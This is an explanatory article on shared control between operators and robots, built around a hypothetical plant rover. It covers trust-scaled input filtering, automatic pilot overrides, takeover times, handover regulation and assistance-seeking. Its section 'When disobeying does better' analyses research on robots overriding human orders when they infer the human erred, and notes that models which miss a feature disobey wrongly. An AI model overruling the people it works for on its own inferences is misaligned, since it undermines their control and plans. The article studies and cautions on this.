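Broad and colleagues chose the range of cutoffs after analysing people's joystick movements, which carried nearly all their information between 0.1 and 2.5 hertz. The last two columns below apply the standard formulas for this type of filter, a fourth-order Butterworth. They show how much of a once-a-second wiggle of the joystick gets through the filter, and how late a slow, steady movement arrives:

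| Trust | Cutoff | Speed | Wiggle that gets through | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 Hz | 10% | Almost none | 4.0 s |
| 0.5 | 0.46 Hz | 50% | 5% | 0.9 s |
| 0.7 | 1.09 Hz | 70% | 82% | 0.4 s |
| 0.9 | 2.21 Hz | 90% | Nearly all | 0.2 s |

The formula cubes trust, so an operator with a trust of 0.5 gets half the speed but only about a sixth of the full 3 hertz. Broad and colleagues reason that skilled users move quickly only when the crane can follow, while a novice's quick movements tend to be overshoots and corrections.

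The filter delays the least trusted operators most. On a rover with lagging video, an extra 0.9-second delay could make a struggling driver steer worse, which would lower their score again. However, the software scores the path after filtering and slowing it, so an operator with a low trust score is scored on an easier path. Trust could then rise until the filter lets the same rough movements through again.

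### Less effort for the controller

The researchers recruited 22 people and removed two who had misunderstood the task. Everyone began with three practice trials, at trust levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The software updated trust after each trial, and the average of the three results became that person's starting level. Trust then stayed at this level for the static group, while the software kept updating it after every trial for the adaptive group.

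Both groups steered the load through five easy, five medium and five hard mazes. The easy mazes had about three turns, while the hard ones had about ten and corridors half as wide.

Broad and colleagues compared the average effort the controller needed in each trial to make the load follow the requested path. The groups did not differ significantly in the easy or medium mazes. In the hard mazes, the controller needed significantly less effort with the adaptive group (p < 0.01). Broad and colleagues conclude that the person and the automation spent less time working against each other.

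Controller effort was the only measure of performance, so the study doesn't show that adaptive trust made the work faster or safer. The researchers did not compare collisions, and they acknowledge that filtering and slowing the input can make a task take longer. Effort was also averaged over time, which favours slow driving. If a load takes 40 seconds instead of 20 to cover a path, the winch moves half as fast on average. A rule that slowed every operator down might therefore have reduced effort too.

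Broad and colleagues counter that effort fell during the experiment even for the seven people whose trust, and therefore speed, went up. But effort also fell in the static group, so practice could explain the drop. The static group's commands also passed through a filter and a speed limit, so the comparison shows the effect of updating the limits rather than of having them. A designer would need a third group, with trust fixed at 1, to find out whether a rover should limit its operator at all.

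### Competence and willingness

Models of a robot's trust in people have since become a small field. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, call such trust "artificial trust" and distinguish it from a robot's prediction of how much people trust it, which OPTIMo makes. They searched papers from 2013 to 2023 and kept 101 of the 1,916 results, selecting those that tested a mathematical model of either kind in an experiment.

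One of their examples is a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot can offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery. The robot limits the person by reallocating tasks, without restricting their individual movements. Similarly, a rover could take over at the bend beside the ditch if its operator oversteers there, and let them drive the rest of the track at full speed.

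Someone may drop dishes because they lack competence, but a competent person may also fail at a task because they don't want to do it. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, treats competence and willingness as separate parts of a person's trustworthiness. Both depend on the task and the circumstances, so a robot that trusts someone to drive a car should not infer that they can fly a plane.

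Suppose two people could take over the rover, and invented scores describe how likely each is to succeed if they try and how likely each is to try:

| Operator | Competence | Willingness | Chance that the task gets done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, but busy with an alarm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27% |
| Trainee with time to spare | 0.4 | 0.9 | 36% |

The experienced operator and the trainee need different treatment, even though averaging each person's two scores would give similar results, 0.60 for the experienced operator and 0.65 for the trainee. The rover could help the trainee by limiting the speed, but a speed limit would not help the experienced operator, who needs someone else to deal with the alarm. The crane's score would not reveal the experienced operator's problem, because it rates only the commands that a person gives.

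Willingness is hard to observe. Centeio Jorge ran an experiment in which people helped two software agents collect items in a simulated supermarket, under conditions meant to change their ability, their goodwill toward the agents or their integrity. It was difficult to turn these traits into behaviour that an agent could detect. People seemed to choose tasks more by weighing the reward against the time and effort than by their relationship with the agents. Centeio Jorge suggests that a machine could instead ask its teammates what they can and want to do.

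In a later experiment, one simulated rescue robot divided the work according to what participants said they were willing to do, and another divided it equally by effort. Participants wanted robots to consider their willingness only when the task wasn't critical, and put efficiency first when it was urgent. On a routine round, the rover might therefore avoid sending an operator down the narrow track behind the tanks if they dislike driving it, but during a gas leak it should ask whoever can drive there best.

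An operator's trust in the robot can also affect how far the robot should trust the operator. In another of Centeio Jorge's examples, a person drives a car while software gives instructions and takes over if it detects danger. Before relying on a warning not to change lanes, the software has to estimate whether the driver will follow it, which depends partly on how much the driver trusts the software. Similarly, if puddles have set off the rover's ditch warning ten times today, the operator will probably ignore the next warning. The rover then has a reason to brake earlier, even though the operator's driving hasn't changed.

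### An override that doesn't score the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It replaces the pilot's commands completely, but only for a few seconds. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system checks the aircraft's projected path using satellite positioning and a stored terrain map.

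If that path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the ground, according to Edwards Air Force Base in the US. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system.

According to Air Combat Command, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure before the Air Force adopted the system. By July 2020, the research laboratory credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system in its F-16s.

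Two of the rescued pilots had blacked out from high acceleration over Nevada. The system took control at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other. Futurism quotes the Air Force Safety Center as saying that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft, but that their own actions would have come too late.

These figures count successes, not unnecessary takeovers or failures to prevent a crash, and the later total comes from the company that sells the system. But an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has little chance of surviving without help, so each such case is strong evidence that the override worked.

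Auto GCAS applies the same test to expert and beginner pilots without rating them, and it leaves both in full control during ordinary flight. A speed limit based on trust, by contrast, slows a distrusted operator everywhere, even in the middle of a wide, dry track.

A rover could use the same principle by calculating its stopping distance. If it brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it needs 1.2 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, and 0.35 metres from half that speed. It would ignore the joystick and brake only when the ditch came within that distance. An operator could then creep up to the edge at half speed to inspect it, but the rover would stop itself if the operator drove at the ditch at full speed.

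The rover would also benefit from a stored map, because its camera can mistake a puddle for the edge of the track. But an error of a few metres matters far more for a rover beside a ditch than for an aircraft thousands of feet up. The rover would need precise positioning and a wider margin, and the wider margin would cause more unnecessary stops.

### When disobeying does better

Auto GCAS prevents ground collisions, which hardly any pilot wants. Most of an operator's questionable commands are less clear-cut, and a robot that overrules them has to infer what the operator really wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed when this is better than obeying.

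In their model, a robot works toward the result a human wants, but only the human knows what that result is. At each step, the human gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human sometimes makes mistakes, and small ones are more likely than large ones. The probability that the human gives a particular order is proportional to exp(value / β), where value is how good the order is and a higher β means a more error-prone human.

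Suppose the rover can take a dry track worth 5 points to the operator or a wet shortcut worth 3. With β at 2, the operator orders the dry track 73% of the time and the shortcut 27%. A rover that always obeys loses 2 points on 27% of its rounds, or 0.54 points per round. A rover that knew the operator preferred the dry track could avoid that loss, but only by disobeying orders to take the shortcut.

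The rover can learn the operator's preference from past orders. Suppose the operator prefers one route by the same 2 points, and the rover initially assigns each route a 50% chance of being the favourite. The operator orders the dry track three times, then the shortcut once. These orders are e², or about 7.4, times as probable if the operator prefers the dry track than if they prefer the shortcut, so the probability that they prefer the dry track is 88%. The rover therefore treats the fourth order as a slip and takes the dry track, which on average gains about 1.5 points over obeying.

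Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the human, choosing the best action based on all the orders it has received, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the human never makes mistakes. The more error-prone the human, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying. But the robot also learns less from each order an error-prone person gives, so it takes longer to work out what that person wants. A rover with a poor driver should therefore wait longer before it starts disobeying than a rover with a good one.

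The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the shortcut passes a dripping valve, and seeing it today is worth 4 points to the operator. The shortcut is now worth 7 points and the dry track is still worth 5, so the fourth order was correct. A rover that considers only the ground conditions still treats the order as a mistake, disobeys it and loses 2 points.

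A missing feature can even make a robot reject an order permanently. For example, the rover might be able to drive at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres per second, and its model might assume that the operator likes or dislikes each extra bit of speed by the same amount. The best speed is then always the fastest or the slowest. If the operator orders 1 metre per second, no preference in the model makes that the single best choice, so the rover never settles on it. Adding a term for the square of the speed lets the model represent a preference for the middle speed, so the rover can obey.

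Simulations by Milli and colleagues showed the same pattern. Robots whose model of the operator's preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what operators care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

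They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders unconditionally and checks in the background whether it would have followed each one if that order were its only evidence. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, picking the preferences that make the orders most probable, should find that it would have followed almost all of them. If it would have disobeyed often, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, which used the first ten orders as the trial period, this test improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

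The test would detect the rover's problem with speed, because an order for 1 metre per second doesn't fit the rover's model. It would miss the problem with the valve, because a single order for either route fits some preference about the ground. The rover would then pass the test and later overrule the operator.

Disobedience also harmed the simulated humans only when the robot chose a worse action. A real operator who orders the shortcut and sees the rover turn the other way may think it is faulty and take over with the joystick. The operator may also have told a colleague to meet the rover at the valve. Because people plan around machines obeying them, a robot that is right slightly more often may still be harder to work with.

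Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience until their models are better. Researchers are still working on how to test this judgement. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for disobedience on ethical grounds.

### Accountability, appeal and a guaranteed override

Even a robot that makes good decisions can make it unclear who is responsible for them. Suppose a forklift crosses the track and the operator steers 20 degrees left to avoid it. The rover's trust in the operator is 0.5, so it turns only 10 degrees and hits the forklift. If the log records only the wheel movement, the operator will appear to have steered too little. The rover should record the requested command, the executed command and the rule that changed it. Investigators could then trace the collision to the scaling, which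 the designer chose. As with blending, a display should show the operator the current limit so they know to turn harder or stop.

A score can also harm a person outside the task. Centeio Jorge notes that people have good reason to fear being classed as untrustworthy, because they may lose a job or be refused a loan. If the plant's managers can see the rover's scores, low ones from a week of driving on slippery gravel could appear in an operator's performance review. Centeio Jorge argues for storing a machine's beliefs about people as explicit, interpretable numbers, so that others can understand and challenge its reasoning. An operator could then point out that their score fell only on wet days, and a supervisor could correct the score.

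An operator whose rover is blocking a command needs an override that works whatever their score is, because an appeal after the shift would come too late. Without that override, a wrong score could limit a good driver to half speed, and the operator and the software could end up in the kind of conflict over control that Chiou and colleagues observed.

An unconditional override is also risky because the person using it may be wrong. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Requiring a deliberate action makes accidental overrides less likely. The rover's operator might have to hold a button for one second, during which the rover would travel a metre at full speed. A command to stop should need no confirmation, since stopping is nearly always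 safe for a rover.

Fighter pilots can override Auto GCAS, but this takes away little of its protection when they need it most, because an unconscious pilot can't use the override. The override is riskier when a pilot is awake but disoriented and believes the aircraft is climbing. A rover operator misled by delayed video is in a similar position. The rover could therefore slow to a crawl and show the measured distance to the edge before accepting an override near the ditch, so that the operator can still go ahead but has time to notice the mistake.

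## Handing control back to the operator safely

Trust-based allocation tends to hand the operator the steering at a bad moment. Suppose a rover has followed a dry track for an hour without a mistake. Its operator's trust is 0.95, so the rover does nearly all the driving while the operator answers emails. Then it rains, the software loses the edge of the track, and the rover drifts toward the ditch. Trust falls, and a rover that allocates control by trust hands over the steering. The operator now has to drive on the hardest ground of the day after an hour of barely looking at the screen.

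This handover comes later the more the operator trusted the rover. In the earlier example of a slow cycle, continuous failure took about 18 seconds to lower estimated trust from 0.65 to 0.60. Starting from 0.95, it would take almost two minutes to reach 0.60. An attentive operator would take the joystick long before that, but an operator whose trust is at 0.95 is the least likely to be watching. The rover therefore needs an earlier trigger for the handover, such as a rain sensor or a map of the difficult stretches.

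### What operators lose while the machine drives

An operator is out of the loop when they have lost awareness or skill because the machine has been in control. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task and an expert system, which is software that makes decisions in a specialist field. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed.

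Operators who kept more control lost much less awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from working with information actively to receiving it passively. An operator watching a rover choose its own turns can look at the video and miss a ditch that they would have to notice if they were steering.

Complacency and a change in feedback can contribute too. An operator who is driving notices wet gravel because the rover responds sluggishly to the joystick, but one who is only watching misses this clue. An alarm can bring the operator's eyes back to the screen in a second or two, but they won't know from it that the left wheels have been slipping for ten minutes. Restoring lost skill takes practice, which is another reason to return the steering to the operator now and then on easy ground, as the early experiments on adaptive automation suggest.

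### How quickly drivers respond

Most of the evidence on handover times comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. Participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals until a request or a hazard made them take over. They took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, with the longest for drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

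Many of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can see the request coming | −0.54 s |
| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
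| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice matters because most of the experiments had people take over several times. A rover operator who gets one handover a month is likely to perform more like a participant on the first attempt than like the average across attempts.

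A slow takeover can still be a good one. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers who have time check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. A designer could minimise takeover time by giving drivers almost no time to respond, but they would then drive badly.

The averages also hide the people most at risk. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals can take much longer than their group's average, and that collisions come from these outliers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report in their review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side, one driver in twenty needs more than 7.8 seconds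 and one in a hundred more than 10.

### Touching the controls and controlling well

Some researchers consider a takeover complete when the driver is physically ready, with hands and feet in place. Liang, Calvert and van Lint prefer to measure up to the driver's first conscious input, usually when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. They argue that physical readiness is largely a reflex and varies little between situations, so measuring it shows little about whether the driver has understood the road.

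Manual driving only begins with the driver's first input, even when that input is conscious. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested what happens next with 22 drivers on a track. Each person drove a 15-second course with a straight and a lane change, then took their hands off the wheel while the car drove itself back to the start. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering for ten runs and then restored it for six.

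One change took the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1. At 15:1, turning the steering wheel by 30 degrees turns the road wheels by 2 degrees, while at 2:1 it turns them by 15. This imitates how much more sensitive a car feels at high speed. According to Kubota (2016), who described the study for Stanford, the drivers knew about the change and could try out the steering on the straight, yet they still steered very differently from before. When the original ratio returned, they had to adapt again and at first turned the wheel too little. All of them still completed the lane change. Changing the steering torque, which is how heavy the wheel feels, required no such adaptation afterwards.

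A warning is therefore not enough when the handling has changed, because the operator has to relearn it by steering. The rover handles differently whenever its speed differs from the operator's last driving speed. At 1 metre per second, the same joystick angle turns the rover twice as fast as at 0.5. An operator who practised at the lower speed will probably oversteer, and one overcorrection beside a ditch may put the rover in it. The rover should slow to the familiar speed before it hands over control, and the handover should happen where the track is wide.

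### The steps of a handover

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already requires car makers to follow a detailed procedure for handing control back to the driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car driving in its lane without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows 130 km/h.

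The car first has to predict that it will need the driver. For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem. The rover could treat the gate and the bend beside the ditch as known events and request a takeover well before it reaches them.

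The request is called a transition demand. When the car issues one, it also switches off any film or game on its own screens, and it must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. It keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. For the rover, the takeover studies favour a sound or a vibrating joystick over a message on a screen that the operator may not be looking at.

The car continuously checks whether the driver is ready to take over. It must detect whether they are in the seat, have their belt on and have shown at least two signs of being available in the last 30 seconds. Blinking, a conscious head movement or an input to the controls can count as a sign. If the signs are missing, the car warns the driver and issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later.

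These limits can add up to a long delay. If a driver falls asleep just after passing the check, the car may take 30 seconds to class them as unavailable, warn them for another 15 and wait at least 10 more for a response to its demand. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels about 2 kilometres. This is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself. Blinking also shows only that a driver is awake, so they may not know what is ahead. The rover could test awareness more directly by asking the operator to tap the obstacle on the video.

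The transfer can then happen in stages. When a driver switches off the lane keeping system, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to another mode that steers or drives continuously, since the driver might not notice. But it may keep a corrective steering function active and gradually reduce its help while the driver gets used to steering. Emergency braking stays on throughout. The rover might give its operator control of speed first, then steering, and keep its own ability to brake for the ditch.

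The operator and the robot then have to agree on who is driving. When a car demands that the driver take over, gripping the wheel is enough only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, although the driver can always override it by steering. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. On the rover, the operator could press a button to accept the steering, and the screen could then show that they have it. Otherwise, the software might give up control when it detects a hand on the joystick, even if the operator is only moving it aside to reach a coffee cup. Any dwell time should start after this confirmation, so that the rover doesn't take control back halfway through the handover.

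If nobody responds, the car performs what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, stopping with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but may start at once if it has a severe fault. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can't use the system again until they restart the engine.

### A time budget at 130 km/h

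The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second. If it waits the minimum 10 seconds before starting to stop, the distance it needs is:

distance = 36.1 · 10 + 36.1² / (2 · 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 metres

| Time after the request | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car asks the driver to take over | 0 m |
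| 2.7 s | Average response in the meta-analysis | 98 m |
| 4 s | Latest time for a stronger warning | 144 m |
| 7.8 s | 95% of the older readers have responded | 282 m |
| 10 s | Earliest start of the safe stop | 361 m |
| 19 s | The car is stationary | 524 m |

The car therefore has to request a takeover at least 524 metres before its motorway exit, which it can locate on a map. Unexpected events are harder, because a camera or radar may not detect a fallen load until it is 200 metres away. The car would reach the load in 5.5 seconds, before some drivers have responded. It needs 163 metres to stop, so it must start braking almost immediately. For a hazard at short range, the car therefore has to avoid a collision without relying on the driver, though it can also request a takeover.

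Liang, Calvert and van Lint call the time left after the driver's first conscious input the takeover buffer. With a time budget of 10 seconds, the average older driver who has been reading has a buffer of 5.7 seconds to understand the road and steady the steering, while one at the 95th percentile has 2.2 seconds. The reviewers recommend a small positive buffer, because people may treat a request that comes far too early as a false alarm.

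The review found no agreement on what the time budget should be. Experiments often use 7 seconds, although the study that made this choice popular found that drivers still had low situation awareness. The review lists 11 studies whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Eight of them recommended the longest budget they tested or a longer one, so those experiments may not have reached the point where more time stops helping. One study recommended 15 seconds at 60 km/h, but another considered 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h.

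Liang, Calvert and van Lint therefore favour time budgets that adapt to the person and the situation. One proposal estimates how long the driver is likely to need, based on how distracted they are and how often they have taken over before, and then adds a fixed margin. Estimated trust could be another input. An operator who trusts the rover a lot is probably looking away more, which would be a reason to call them sooner.

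A slow rover hardly needs a time budget, because it can stop before calling its operator. With the braking assumed earlier, it stops from 1 metre per second in 1.2 metres, and the operator can then study the video for a minute before moving it. If it kept driving while waiting 10 seconds for a response, it would travel 10 more metres without any benefit. But a car in the fast lane of a motorway is in danger if it stops, so its driver needs to take over while it is moving.

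### Remote operators and the rules of 2026

Some vehicles have nobody on board to hand control to. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The package includes a new regulation on the approval of vehicles with such systems. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless enough countries object. The earliest it could be adopted is therefore late January 2027.

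The UN regulations on automated driving systems still provide for handovers, because some systems have a "fallback user" who takes over on request. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, wants that person's role to be clear and the same everywhere. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, it also argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. A handover can make it unclear who was responsible. If a rover passes the steering to its operator one second before it hits a ditch, the log will record a human in control at the moment of the accident. An investigator would also need to know when the rover requested the handover and how much time the operator had to respond.

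Control can pass to someone outside the vehicle, or to someone who doesn't work for its owner. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April proposal for guidance on what an automated vehicle should do when a police officer gives it instructions. The vehicle could hand control to a fallback user if its type of system has one. Otherwise, the manufacturer could rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive.

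A remote operator is in a worse position to take control than a driver who has been reading. They may not know where the vehicle is when the call arrives, the video is delayed, and they can't feel the vehicle move. They may also be looking after several vehicles. Suppose one operator supports five rovers, each of which needs help twice an hour for three minutes. That averages 30 minutes of work an hour, but if rain stops all five rovers at once, the last has to wait 12 minutes. Staffing for the average workload leaves too few operators when bad weather stops every vehicle, so each vehicle has to be able to wait somewhere safe.

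### Asking for help before something goes wrong

A robot can avoid a rushed handover by asking for help before it attempts something difficult. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, worked out when the object-collecting robot discussed earlier under trust repair should ask. The simulated robot took objects from grocery shelves and succeeded in 97% of easy attempts and 75% of hard ones, where an obstacle was in the way. The human-robot team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupted it, and lost 4 points if it failed.

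From the behaviour of 33 people, the researchers estimated a hidden state of trust that was either high or low. When the robot attempted a hard task, people with high trust let it continue 94% of the time and people with low trust only 43%. The average score for each choice follows from these figures:

| Robot's choice in a hard task | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Try, with high trust | 0.94 · (0.75 · 3 − 0.25 · 4) = 1.18 |
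| Try, with low trust | 0.43 · (0.75 · 3 − 0.25 · 4) = 0.54 |
| Ask for help | 1 |

Trying and asking are equally good when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. Below that, the robot should ask. Mangalindan and colleagues got the same threshold from a full planning method that also considers later tasks. Asking is therefore better at low trust mainly because a distrustful supervisor would probably interrupt the robot's attempt, which would then earn no points. Repairing trust contributes little. The estimated chance that a request turns low trust into high trust was 13%, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so the effect may not exist.

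In a test with 18 other people, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with a robot that never asked (p = 0.0007). People also trusted the asking robot more afterwards. However, the gap in scores is larger than the model predicts. It predicts an average of about 76 points for a robot that never asks, and only about 81 even for one whose supervisor never interrupts. Luck in the robot's random failures may have widened the difference. The researchers also didn't test a robot that asked for help in every hard task, regardless of trust. This would have been a useful comparison, because the model gives that simpler rule almost exactly the same expected score as never asking.

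Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, then gave the supervisor a second job, which was to keep a cursor on a moving ball. Using data from 11 people, they modelled trust together with engagement in the second job, which they inferred from how well people tracked the ball. In a hard task, the probability that the supervisor leaves the robot alone is:

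P(rely) = S(0.20 · trust + 0.40 · engagement − 2.7)

S is the logistic function that OPTIMo also uses, and both states run roughly from 0 to 10. A point of engagement counts twice as much as a point of trust:

| Trust | Engagement | Probability of relying on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 87% |
| 4 | 8 | 79% |
| 7 | 4 | 57% |

Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help in an easy task. In a hard task, it asks whenever engagement is below 5. Above that, it asks only if trust is low, and the busier the person is with the ball, the lower trust has to be for the robot to ask.

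The policy calls the operator when they are tracking the ball badly. Mangalindan and Srivastava reason that such an operator is probably watching the robot and about to interrupt. A request also relieves the operator, because the robot stops and waits while they finish with the ball. But the rover's operator may be neglecting their other job because a tank alarm is ringing, and the policy would then give them a stopped rover to deal with as well. Measuring where the operator is looking would help to distinguish the two cases.

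Five people tried both this policy and a robot that never asked. With the policy, the median score rose from 57 to 65.75 and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. This is encouraging, but with five people, one unusual supervisor could account for much of the difference.

### Whether shared control keeps people ready

If operators fall out of the loop because they are only watching, leaving them part of the steering might keep them in it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored levels between manual and automatic control, which researchers had already proposed as a way to keep operators involved and aware. Car researchers have proposed shared control for the same reason.

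In *Effects of trust in human-automation shared control*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2021) had 24 people share steering, braking and acceleration with an automated system in a driving simulator. The longer the drivers looked away from the road, the closer they came to a collision, and this link was stronger for those who trusted the system more. Sharing control thus didn't stop trusting drivers from taking risks with their attention. However, the study measured correlations during shared driving. It doesn't show how well the same people would have taken over completely, or whether they would have been less ready after fully automatic driving.

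In the robot-arm experiment by Pan and colleagues, people trusted the robot more when it had 80% of the control than when it had 20%. If trust also makes people look away, giving the robot a large share of control could undo the benefit of keeping the operator involved. Nobody in that experiment had to take over after a failure.

The operator can also learn the wrong handling from blending. Suppose the rover's authority weight is 0.8 and the software is steering straight ahead. When the operator steers 20 degrees left, the wheels turn 4 degrees. After a complete handover, the same movement turns them 20 degrees, so the steering is five times as sensitive. Russell and colleagues changed the steering ratio by a factor of 7.5, and their drivers needed time to adapt. An operator who is alert and has a hand on the joystick may therefore still oversteer and end up in the ditch.

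Reducing the software's share gradually gives the operator's hand a chance to adjust, provided the steps are the right size. If the human share rises from 20% to 100% in equal steps of 20 percentage points, the first step doubles the joystick's sensitivity and the last raises it by only a quarter. With shares of 20%, 30%, 45%, 67% and 100%, each step makes the joystick about one and a half times as sensitive. The rover could take these steps along a straight, dry stretch before the bend, moving to the next only after the operator has made a few steady corrections.

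## Deciding whether trust should allocate control at all

A rule that allocates control by the operator's trust picks the right driver only when that trust is calibrated. There are four cases, since the rover may or may not be capable of driving the next stretch of track, and the operator may or may not trust it to. Suppose that ending up in the ditch carries a penalty of 100 points. This happens on 1% of stretches when a capable rover drives, 20% when an incapable one does and 3% when the operator does. The effort of steering adds 4 points to each stretch the operator drives. The average penalty per stretch is therefore 1 point for a capable rover, 20 for an incapable one and 7 for the operator.

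| Rover | Operator | Driver under the trust rule | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | Trusts it | Rover | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Capable | Distrusts it | Operator | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Incapable | Trusts it | Rover | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Incapable | Distrusts it | Operator | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The rule errs in both miscalibrated cases, and with these figures overtrust costs about twice as much as distrust.

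Suppose the rover is capable on 80% of stretches. Letting it always drive loses 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 20 = 4.8 points on average. If the operator's trust is right on a share m of stretches, both where the rover is capable and where it isn't, following that trust loses 9.6 − 7.4 · m points on average. Trust therefore has to be right on at least 65% of stretches for following it to be better than always letting the rover drive. If it is right on 80%, the average loss falls to 3.7 points. The same calculation works for other signals, so a designer can compare them with trust by how often each is right.

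### What trust responds to besides capability

Some of the best evidence on how operators judge an unreliable robot comes from Munjal Desai, Holly Yanco and their colleagues. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues varied the reliability of a real robot's autonomy while people operated it on a slalom course. Participants could switch between a fully autonomous mode and a shared one, and a second task kept them so busy that they needed the autonomy to finish in time.

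Operators did respond to the robot's capability: drops in reliability affected their trust, as well as how often and when they switched modes. But in a regression analysis, participants' trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A rover operator who has steered poorly with the joystick all morning may therefore report a different level of trust in the driving software, even if it performs exactly as it did the day before.

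The project's report on Grantome, a research-grants website, also states that reducing operators' situation awareness increased their trust in the robot. This could be a problem for a rule that allocates control by trust. If the rover's video became blurry, the operator would know less about the track and might trust the rover more, and the rule would then give the rover more control.

People can also trust a machine more after things go wrong. Williams and colleagues found this when they fitted their model of coupled trust and self-confidence to data from 340 people playing an online game. Players steered a penguin around six obstacles and decided before each of ten rounds whether to switch on an "automation assistant", which only scaled their mouse movements by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5. After each round, players rated their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence.

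In the fitted model, each player's trust and self-confidence are either high or low. When a player who is low in both hits more obstacles and takes longer than in the previous round, the model predicts an over 98% chance that their trust will be high in the next round. Their self-confidence almost always stays low. Williams and colleagues suggest that such players blame themselves for the worse result. A nervous new operator might likewise trust the rover more after a near miss if they think they caused it by nudging the joystick.

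The model also estimates that 81% of players trusted the assistant before using it, so we can infer little about the rover from an operator's trust on the first day.

### How well trust predicts who takes control

Whether or not trust is a good guide to capability, it appears to predict only weakly what the operator will do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review, confirmed that the correlation between the two across people is quite low on average. It also found that, in experiments that varied reliability, better automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual use.

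If improving the rover's software raised an operator's trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale, their use of the software might rise by only 10 points. A rover that set its authority weight equal to trust would then do more of the steering than the operator would choose to give it.

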